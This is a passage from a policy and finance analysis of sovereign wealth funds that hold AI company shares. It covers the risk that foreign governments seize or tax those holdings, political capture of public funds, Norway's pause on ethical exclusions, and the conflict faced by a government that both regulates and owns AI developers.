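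The fund had much less time to act in Russia. Russian troops invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February 2022, and that Sunday Norway's government announced that the fund would sell its Russian shares, which had been worth about $3 billion at the end of 2021. The Moscow exchange didn't open for share trading the next day. Nearly four years after the invasion, the fund's Expert Council (Ekspertrådet for SPU, 2026) found that Western sanctions and Russian countermeasures still made the shares almost impossible to sell.

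The council warned that in the extreme case Norway's fund could face higher taxes, regulatory intervention and even confiscation. The fund's size makes it visible, and foreigners don't always distinguish it from the Norwegian state. The council sees the freeze on Russia's reserves as a response to an illegal war, but thinks it could weaken the protection of state money in countries that see the war differently.

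It still recommends investing broadly, partly because today's tensions are probably no worse than those of most of the past 150 years, so investors should already earn a higher return for bearing them. This argument applies to risks that all investors share, such as a war that hurts everyone's profits, but not to risks that only state-owned funds face, because private investors largely set share prices and have no reason to demand a higher return for those. If Norway alone had a 0.5 percent chance each year of losing the American half of its fund, it would lose an average of 0.25 percent of the fund a year, with no higher return to make up for it.

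### Why AI companies are likely targets

Companies become a fund's largest holdings because they are valuable and hard to replace, and governments want control over them for the same reasons. Norges Bank notes that the technology behind the concentrated index is part of the rivalry between large economies. The Congressional Research Service reports that many of the US government's deals with private firms involve semiconductors, critical minerals or quantum computing. In Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026), Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, compares the government's shareholdings to "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund".

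European governments also intervene. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker, and a court put the owner's shares under an administrator. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars, and a leading AI developer would matter far more to its home government.

The host government may take AI profits just when a fund that holds AI shares as insurance needs them. If AI displaces workers, American workers lose pay too, and their government will look to AI profits for money. In the earlier displacement example, citizens lost 100 in wages while a fund with 50 in AI shares gained 75. If the US government then took half of every AI company, the fund's shares would drop from 125 to 62.5 and its gain from 75 to 12.5. If there were a 40 percent chance of this whenever AI displaced workers, the fund's average gain in those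 cases would be 50.

The simple portfolio rule gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing half of the AI holding lowers its expected return by half a percentage point. If this cuts the expected premium, m, from 4 to 3.5 percent, the weight for the country that AI hurts falls from 120 to 110 percent of the fund. The change is small, but the rule understates the problem because it ignores when the loss would happen.

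A host government could also get much of the money through ordinary taxes. Raising the corporate tax rate from 21 to 35 percent would cut owners' after-tax profit by 18 percent, from 79 to 65 dollars out of every 100. The increase would apply equally to American and foreign owners, so a foreign fund would have little ground to complain.

Voluntary government stakes might protect foreign owners a little. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. A stake that size would give the government a reason to want the company to grow. The government would still have no reason to spare foreign shareholders, since taxing their dividends would not reduce its own dividends.

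### What a fund can do about it

The cheapest way to reduce this risk is to own AI companies in more countries. A global index already provides some of this diversification because it includes TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. But Taiwan has geopolitical risks too, and all three companies depend heavily on American customers.

Investing only in friendly countries would reduce this risk less than one might expect. The Expert Council calculates that NATO countries already make up 77.5 percent of the Norwegian benchmark, and 88 percent together with NATO's global partners. Such a rule would therefore keep the American shares and exclude Taiwanese ones, including TSMC. It would also require knowing which countries will be friendly to Norway in 20 years. The council notes that the United States has tied tariffs to other countries' views on its wish to annex Greenland.

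Selling American shares would reduce the risk directly. Suppose a fund moves 10 percent of its money from American AI shares to shares elsewhere. If the United States later takes a half stake in its AI companies, the fund saves 5 percent of its value. If American AI shares return 3 percentage points more a year in the meantime, the fund loses 0.3 percent a year. The move pays off on average only if the chance of a seizure is above 6 percent a year. But if the fund expects no extra return from American AI shares, the only drawback is a less diversified portfolio. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said in January that he saw no reason to leave, because the fund's American holdings reflect the size of the market.

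AI assets at home are safe from foreign taxes, but few countries have AI companies worth owning. Britain started a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about $675 million, or 0.04 percent of what Anthropic was worth in December. A country could build data centres instead, but it would probably need American chips, and American export controls could cut off the supply. Domestic assets also lose value when the home economy does badly, which is when citizens need the fund most.

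A tax treaty can save a state fund a lot of money. The Senate Finance Committee's *Ending Tax Breaks for Massive Sovereign Wealth Funds Act* describes a bill to end the section 892 tax exemption for the largest state investors. According to Proskauer's *New Bill Would Deny Section 892 Benefits to Certain Sovereign Wealth Funds*, the 2023 bill would have spared most countries with an American tax treaty or free trade agreement. Norway has a tax treaty and Singapore has a trade agreement, but Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have neither. A Gulf fund with $200 billion in American shares paying dividends of 1.2 percent would have lost $720 million a year to the 30 percent withholding tax.

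But section 899 was meant to override treaties, so a treaty protects investors only as long as Congress respects it. Norway also has no investment treaty with the United States that would let it take a dispute over a levy to international arbitrators, so it would have to sue in American courts. Better treaties would take years to negotiate, and the other side would want something in return.

Norway relies mostly on convincing other governments that its fund is only a financial investor. Norges Bank thinks this matters more than before, but the fund's ethical exclusions make governments harder to convince. American authorities reacted strongly when the fund excluded Walmart and, in 2025, the machinery maker Caterpillar. In November 2025 Norway's parliament asked for a review of the ethical rules, and the finance ministry adopted temporary ones. Under the temporary rules, the fund's Council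 on Ethics gives Norges Bank the names of problem companies so that the bank can raise its concerns with them.

In October 2026, a government commission recommended giving Norges Bank more responsibility for following up companies (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026). It also proposed investing in some companies tied to nuclear weapons, which drew furious criticism (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). Schjerva warns that Google, Microsoft, Tesla and other big technology companies could in practice be largely safe from exclusion (*Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, 2026).

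A purely financial role makes it less likely that a government will single Norway out, but it gives no protection against a tax on every shareholder. Changing the rules soon after an American complaint may also teach other governments that complaining works. And if Norwegians think the fund will hold the big AI companies however those companies behave, the fund could lose some of the public support it needs to keep its shares through a crash.

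## Political control of the fund and its influence on AI rules

Politicians can steer a public wealth fund's money towards favoured companies, regions or donors. And if a government comes to rely on AI profits, AI companies gain influence over it, because strict rules for them would shrink the fund. Both problems are forms of capture, in which politicians or companies control a public body for their own ends. Keeping ministers away from investment decisions helps against favouritism, but they can still go easy on AI companies to protect the fund's value.

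### What happens when politicians choose investments

*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) covers 2,662 deals that 29 state funds made between 1984 and 2007. The deals were takeovers, purchases of unlisted companies and large negotiated stakes in listed ones. Seven of the funds had politicians in their management, and eight relied mainly on outside managers.

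| Deals by funds with | Politicians | No politicians | Outside managers | No outside managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deals in the home country | 45% | 31% | 8% | 37% |
| Average stake bought | 49% | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Change in the industry's price-earnings ratio after a year | −2.6% | −0.8% | +2.5% | −0.8% |

The price-earnings ratio is a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share. Most of the companies were unlisted and had no share price, so the study used the average ratio of listed companies in the same industry and country. When it gave larger deals more weight, funds with politicians in charge were 41 percentage points more likely to invest at home. Those funds also bought into industries with higher ratios, which then fell. In the fifth of deals that involved listed companies, the shares these funds bought did 16 percent worse over the next six months.

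If politicians had been good at finding local firms that banks had overlooked, investments in those firms should have done well. The results fit better with politicians chasing fashionable industries and propping up local ones. But seven Asian funds made 2,045 of the deals, so the results depend heavily on a few institutions. Bernstein and colleagues also recorded each fund's management only once, in 2008, and found no significant difference when they measured companies' profits instead of their share prices. And a government might put politicians in charge because it wants to develop its own economy, in which case the fund's purpose would explain the home investments. The researchers say they can't separate cause from effect.

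American pension funds allow a better test, because old laws mostly determine who sits on their boards. *Political Representation and Governance* (Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh, 2018) studied private equity, where the choice of fund manager makes a large difference to returns. It matched 13,559 investments from 1990 to 2011 with the boards of the 212 pension funds that made them. Texas set the makeup of its teachers' pension board in 1974, and Florida set the makeup of its board in 1970, long before private equity mattered to either fund, so poor private equity returns can't have caused the boards to become political.

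Pension funds' yearly private equity returns after fees were 0.9 percentage points lower for each additional 10 percent of board seats held by officials whom other officials had appointed. They were 0.5 points lower for the same increase in officials who sat on the board because of their job, such as a state treasurer. If a ten-member board replaced two members appointed by the pension plan with two appointed officials, its private equity would earn 1.8 points less a year. If private equity made up 17 percent of the fund, as in Alaska, the whole fund would earn about 0.3 points less. That is roughly $280 million a year for a fund of Alaska's size, although Alaska's fund isn't a pension fund and its trustees may behave differently.

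Boards with more officials put more money into funds in their own state, especially property and venture capital funds, and these did badly. The officials knew enough about finance, so ignorance doesn't explain the results. *The influence of political bias in state pension funds* (2015) notes that researchers often give a more innocent explanation for local investing, that investors know nearby firms better, but better knowledge should raise returns, and here they fell.

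At a $10 billion pension fund, an extra $100,000 in campaign contributions from the finance industry to politicians on the board was also associated with a return 0.24 percentage points lower. In one of the worst cases, a former Connecticut state treasurer, who had a business degree and had worked as an investment banker, took bribes to place pension money with certain private equity funds. One of those funds received $27.5 million in 1998 and returned 8 cents on the dollar.

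States with many officials on their boards may also differ in other ways that lower returns. Returns did change when a board's make-up changed, which makes that explanation less likely, but only 37 of the 212 funds changed their boards. Private equity also gives officials far more opportunity to do favours than an index of listed shares does.

### Alaska's disputes

Alaska's governor appoints all six trustees of the state's fund, including two from the cabinet. In December 2021 the trustees voted five to one to dismiss the executive director, Angela Rodell, a few months after the fund had reported an annual return of almost 30 percent. Rodell had defended the 5 percent limit on withdrawals, while Governor Dunleavy wanted to withdraw more and pay larger dividends. Investigators hired by the legislature concluded in 2022 that the trustees had acted within their legal powers, and found no proof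 that the governor had ordered the dismissal. These findings are not very reassuring, because a governor who appoints every trustee can choose people who share the governor's views and has little need to give them orders.

In April 2024 a local news site published leaked emails in which the fund's staff worried that a trustee who ran a private equity firm was arranging for them to meet her business contacts. The emails show staff felt pressure, but they don't prove any money was misdirected. The pension study suggests the worry was reasonable, since connections hurt returns most in private equity.

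The trustees had also set up a programme to invest in Alaska, giving $200 million to two outside managers. One of them backed Peter Pan Seafood, a fish processor that collapsed in 2024. The programme was only about 0.2 percent of the fund's present value, so its losses couldn't do much damage, but it still drew the fund into arguments about which Alaskan businesses deserve money.

Politicians can also try to control how a fund uses its votes. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) mentions a bill before Alaska's legislature that would have the state's fund oppose sustainability standards.

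### Should Norway's fund pay for Norwegian AI?

Because Norway's fund invests only abroad, local companies have little reason to lobby its managers. AI has revived calls for it to invest at home. Haraldsen (2026) argues in *Kan Oljefondet bygge Norges KI-fremtid?* that Norway got rich by insisting on its own industry and expertise instead of leaving the oil to American companies, and that it should do the same with AI. He cites the author Ishita Barua, who wants the fund to make long-term investments in Norwegian research, infrastructure and education.

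The oil comparison is imperfect because Norway owned the oil fields, so foreign companies had to accept its terms, while an AI developer can go elsewhere. Supporting research and education also doesn't require a fund to own anything, because Parliament can already pay for them through the budget, which draws on the fund every year. Tor W. Andreassen, a Norwegian professor whom Haraldsen also cites, wants Parliament to do this by spending less oil money on running costs and more on investment. If the fund had to choose among Norwegian AI companies, ministries and regions would lobby for their own candidates.

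Most economists are sceptical of funds that invest at home. The Kent Clark Center asked economists in 2024 whether an American sovereign fund investing in domestic infrastructure, new technology or strategic industries would bring substantial benefits over ten years.

| Panel | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Clark Center, general economists | 1 | 14 | 21 | 4 |
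| Kent Clark Center, finance economists | 4 | 8 | 20 | 1 |

Their comments focus on who would choose the investments and where the money would come from. Eugene Fama, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, expected most of the money to go to "politically attractive projects". Oliver Hart of Harvard pointed out that the government can already invest, and that its decisions would be just as political inside a fund. Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton was uncertain and thought the outcome depended critically on how the fund was governed.

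The poll is good evidence against an American fund that borrows to invest at home, but weaker evidence against one that receives AI shares for free and swaps them for a world index, which the poll didn't cover. Several of the sceptics said a fund makes sense for Norway because it had oil income to save. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution added that Norway invests abroad.

### A regulator that owns what it regulates

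Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, share the senator's worry about concentrated power but don't think public ownership would reduce it. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that ownership would tempt the government to remove rules, suppress competition and push AI into places where it doesn't belong. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the public's stake would double too, so the fund's managers would want Nvidia to sell more chips as much as any other shareholder would. Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires accept the idea because they expect favorable policy to be worth more than the shares they give up.

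Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, who thinks a government with a stake in an AI lab might hesitate to act against the lab over safety or competition.

A government already has some of this conflict because it taxes profits. For every $100 in pre-tax profit that a safety rule costs AI companies, the US government loses $21 at a corporate tax rate of 21 percent. If it also owned 5 percent of the companies, it would lose about $4 more, and if it owned half, it would lose about $60 in total. The rule would protect people equally well in each case. A 5 percent gift therefore barely changes the government's incentives, while a 50 percent levy almost triples what it loses from a strict rule.

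Sanders and Schneier would rather tax AI companies, such as through Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use, and have governments build public AI models to compete with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a model built by Swiss public institutions that is far more open than the leading commercial models but much less capable. A tax on energy use would also make public revenue depend on data centres, so it would only reduce the conflict. In August, Schneier and Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) went further and made the case for full public ownership. This is broadly consistent with their earlier view, because they object to the state needing the companies' profits, not to the state controlling AI.

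Their main example is less convincing. They say Norway's fund owned large stakes in oil companies without making them greener, and that the country's dependence on oil held back its climate policy. But the fund holds only a small percentage of each company, and the country's dependence comes from its oil fields and the 67 percent of Equinor that the state owns directly. Norway has also been willing to make the industry cleaner, and has taxed carbon emissions from its oil platforms since 1991. But it has kept looking for more oil and has not been willing to make the industry much smaller.

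The argument for public ownership is based on the voting power that comes with shares. The People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, argues that ownership gives a government "more fine-tuned control" than regulation, and that the government can use this control at once instead of waiting years for a new law. For example, the Trump administration used a special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing a plant in Illinois. The think tank also notes that critics make contradictory claims, both that state owners chase profit and that they ignore it. It thinks state owners' behavior depends on what the officials in charge want.

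Wilkins and Tucker, who work at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, add that voters have no say in whether a developer rewards engagement over accuracy or runs its data centres on gas. A public director could raise these questions inside the company. They concede that a timid government might vote with management and that a corrupt one might use its board seats to enrich the president's family. They propose that Congress oversee how the government votes.

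The U.S. Steel case supports special voting rights more than it supports ownership. The government didn't need half of the profits to save the plant, because its share came with a veto over certain decisions. A similar share in an AI developer could let the state block the release of a dangerous model without making the budget depend on the developer's profits. The state could also use its veto for bad reasons. The People's Policy Project plays down this danger because President Trump has done little with the state companies he already controls. But those companies run the post, trains and power stations, and control of the leading AI models would be far more tempting to misuse.

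The think tank is more convincing when it says that governments can already bully companies they don't own. It cites the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable model in June, which the government forced without holding any shares. Refusing public ownership therefore keeps the state from having a financial reason to protect AI companies, but it doesn't keep politicians from interfering with them.

### What tobacco money did to American states

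For decades, American states have drawn some of their revenue from an industry they regulate. In 1998, 46 states settled their lawsuits against the big cigarette makers for about $206 billion over 25 years. The payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so a state loses money when people quit smoking.

In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. The company warned that this could bankrupt it and stop its payments to the states. More than 30 states then supported its request for a smaller bond, and many later passed laws that limit the size of such bonds. The states have also spent very little of the money from the company's payments on helping people quit smoking.

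The states protected the tobacco industry's ability to pay, but they didn't protect smoking itself. Nearly every state has raised its cigarette tax since the settlement, and the proportion of American adults who smoke fell from about 24 percent in 1998 to below 12 percent in 2022. Federal rules and changing attitudes explain part of this, but the states clearly didn't just do what the industry wanted.

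This is only partly reassuring about AI. A higher cigarette tax both reduces smoking and raises money, so it served a state's health goals and its budget. Delaying an AI model for safety tests raises no money, and a government that owned half the developer would lose income from the delay. The closest parallel to 2003 would be an AI company facing ruinous damages for harm it has caused. A state that relied on the company's dividends would have the same motive to shield it as the states had then.

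Several states sold bonds backed by their future tobacco settlement payments, which gave them cash immediately and passed part of the risk to the bondholders. A state that sells donated AI shares and buys a broad index similarly reduces its financial stake in AI companies. This protects both the fund's money and the regulator's independence.

### Norway's pause on ethical exclusions

Norway's rules for its fund have come under similar pressure, although Norway doesn't regulate the American technology companies it invests in. For about 20 years an independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies the fund should drop, and published its advice after Norges Bank had decided. According to Gjerde and Andreassen's *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst* (2026), Finance Minister Stoltenberg won a majority in Parliament in November 2025 for suspending this work. ICAN Norge, which campaigns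 against nuclear weapons, objects in *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* that Parliament skipped its usual committee stage. Under the temporary rules the fund can't exclude any company on ethical grounds.

The immediate cause was a dispute over companies with links to Israel's military. Tollersrud (2026) recounts in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* that the exclusion of Caterpillar, whose machines the Israeli army used, made Stoltenberg fear that the same reasoning would force the fund to sell its shares in a large American technology company. He argued that selling shares in some of the world's biggest companies would conflict with the fund's purpose as a broad index fund.

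Dropping Caterpillar makes almost no difference to the fund's returns, but dropping the seven largest American technology companies could make a large one, because they made up roughly 12 percent of the fund. If the fund had to sell all seven and they then beat its other investments by 5 percentage points a year, its annual return would be 0.6 percentage points lower. That is about 130 billion kroner a year, more than a fifth of what the state plans to withdraw in 2027. If the seven lagged by 5 percentage points instead, the fund would gain as much.

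The pause shows that when a few companies make up a large share of a fund, a government may decide that it can't apply its ethical rules to them. Norway did so with stakes of about 1.5 percent and negligible voting power. The pause was unrelated to AI regulation, however, and fear of an American reaction may have mattered as much as the prospect of lost returns.

The government's committee, led by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, published its proposals, NOU 2026:11, in October 2026. The council would still judge whether a company is involved in serious ethical breaches but would no longer recommend a response. NHH, the business school where one of the committee's members teaches, explains that Norges Bank would normally try to influence the company first and exclude it only if that failed. The proposal on nuclear weapons covers only makers from allied countries that are recognised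 nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The committee also wants the bank to rehearse its response to sudden wars.

Whether these rules would be more open is disputed. NHH reports that the public would still learn which companies the fund excludes and why. But Tollersrud reports that the council's advice to the bank would no longer be public, so the public could not see when the bank had rejected a warning about a large company. According to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026), the committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones.

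The critics' strongest argument, made by Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu, is that weakening the council invites interests at home and abroad to pressure the Norwegian authorities. An outside council let ministers tell an angry foreign government that the advice came from someone else. But a central bank that weighs all the evidence in private may be harder to lobby than a council whose recommendations make headlines.

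The proposals are not yet law. Norway's News in English reports that the government will consult on them before making its own proposal. The minority Labour government needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budgets, and both parties attacked the proposal on nuclear weapons. LO (2026), the national trade union confederation, expects new rules from 2027, and Stoltenberg has promised that the rules will follow the UN and OECD guidelines on human rights and business.

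### An independent manager and a fixed index

In the United States, the 1935 Social Security Act would have built up a large reserve, and politicians debated investing it in private companies. The Hoover Institution recounts that Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported Social Security, feared this would give Washington too much power over business. Many New Deal supporters agreed, and Congress allowed the reserve to hold only special government bonds. This kept the government from using the reserve to influence companies, but within four years Congress had largely given up on building the reserve.

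Hoover's model for a modern fund is CPP Investments, which manages more than C$700 billion for Canada's national pension plan. An independent process selects its directors for their expertise, and the directors appoint the management and set the investment policy. Changing the fund's governing law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. Bernstein and colleagues also found that funds with outside managers made only 8 percent of their deals at home, which supports this approach.

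Alaska's fund is an independent corporation too, but the governor appoints its whole board. How board members are appointed seems to matter more than the fund's legal form. Rules that are hard to change protect bad boards as well as good ones, as the American pension funds show. A government should therefore be sure of its appointment rules before making them hard to change.

A fixed index removes most opportunities for favours, because nobody has to choose between companies. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance calculates that about 97 percent of the value of Norway's fund comes from the money the state paid in and the return on its index. European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* reports that the managers' own choices have still added 400 to 600 billion kroner. A new fund without Norway's record of competent managers should probably forgo such gains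 and follow a fixed index.

An index also weakens the regulator's conflict of interest. Suppose a new rule costs AI developers 100 in profit but saves 70 for the companies that buy their services. A fund that owns 1 percent of every company loses 0.3, while a fund that owns 50 percent of every developer and nothing else loses 50. Ministers still decide what goes into the index, but a change to a published index is much easier to spot than a favour to one company.

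### Small stakes and passive votes

Norway's fund may not own more than 10 percent of the voting shares in a listed company. The research doesn't directly support any particular limit. Bernstein and colleagues found that funds with politicians involved bought smaller stakes on average than other funds, so small stakes don't guarantee good behaviour. The better argument for a limit is that regulating a company costs the state more when the state owns a larger stake in it.

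A state with a large stake could promise not to influence shareholder votes, either by voting in the same proportions as everyone else or, as Dean Baker suggests, by holding non-voting shares. If a company has 100 votes, the state might hold 50, the founders 15 and other investors 35. When the state copies the other shareholders, the founders have 15 of the 50 votes that determine the result, so their influence rises from 15 to 30 percent. Passive voting keeps ministers out of company decisions, but it strengthens the people whose power Senator Sanders wants to reduce.

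The state could instead delegate its votes to someone independent. Norway leaves voting to its fund's managers, who follow published guidelines. According to Wilkins and Tucker, the fund uses its votes to limit executive pay and to promote employee representation on boards and the hiring of women. The government has also told it to push companies towards net-zero emissions by 2050. Even a fund that presents itself as a purely financial investor therefore takes political positions. Other governments probably tolerate this because the fund has only about 1.5 percent of the votes and can rarely decide the outcome. An American fund with half the votes would control the outcome, and if it delegated them, the political fight would be over who the delegate should be.

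### Publication, payouts and the Santiago Principles

Publishing a fund's holdings makes political favours visible. Researchers could measure the damage on American pension boards only because the funds name their trustees in annual reports and data on their investments are available. Bernstein and colleagues had no such data for sovereign funds, so they estimated results from industry averages. They mention that openness can let other investors copy a fund's strategy, but this hardly matters for a fund that follows a public index.

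Openness also exposes a fund to political pressure. When Norwegians learned that their fund had invested in companies linked to the war in Gaza, the resulting scandal ended with the suspension of the ethics council. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) still describes transparency as necessary for public trust, though it allows limits where the fund's financial interests require them. Secrecy would have avoided the scandal, but citizens could not then have objected to investments made in their name.

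Regular payouts give citizens a reason to watch how politicians treat the fund. This protection has been weak in Alaska, where politicians have cut the dividend whenever the state needed the money. Giving citizens seats on the board doesn't help much either. In the pension study, giving members elected by the plan's participants another 10% of board seats lowered private equity returns by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year, mostly because those members had less financial experience.

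Payouts can also make the regulator's conflict worse by turning every citizen into an AI investor. If the Sanders fund paid out 5 percent of $7 trillion a year, a safety law that cut the value of its shares by 10 percent would cost each American about $100 a year. With an $800 billion fund paying at the same rate, each person would lose only about $12. Voters would notice a $100 loss, and AI companies would draw attention to it. Wilkins and Tucker expect the actual dividends to be only tens of billions of dollars a year, which would greatly reduce this pressure. Paying people from a diversified fund would avoid most of the problem.

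Under the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code from 2008, funds should keep their managers independent, invest on financial grounds and publish relevant financial information. The study by Bernstein and colleagues covers deals only up to 2007, so it can't show whether the code changed behaviour. But they found in 2012 that consistent figures on returns were still hard to get for most funds. Abu Dhabi's largest fund, for example, published only its average returns over 20 and 30 years. The code also lets a fund invest for political reasons if it discloses them, and a government that breaks the code faces no penalty. An AI fund could therefore follow every principle and still have a president's allies voting half the shares in companies the president regulates.
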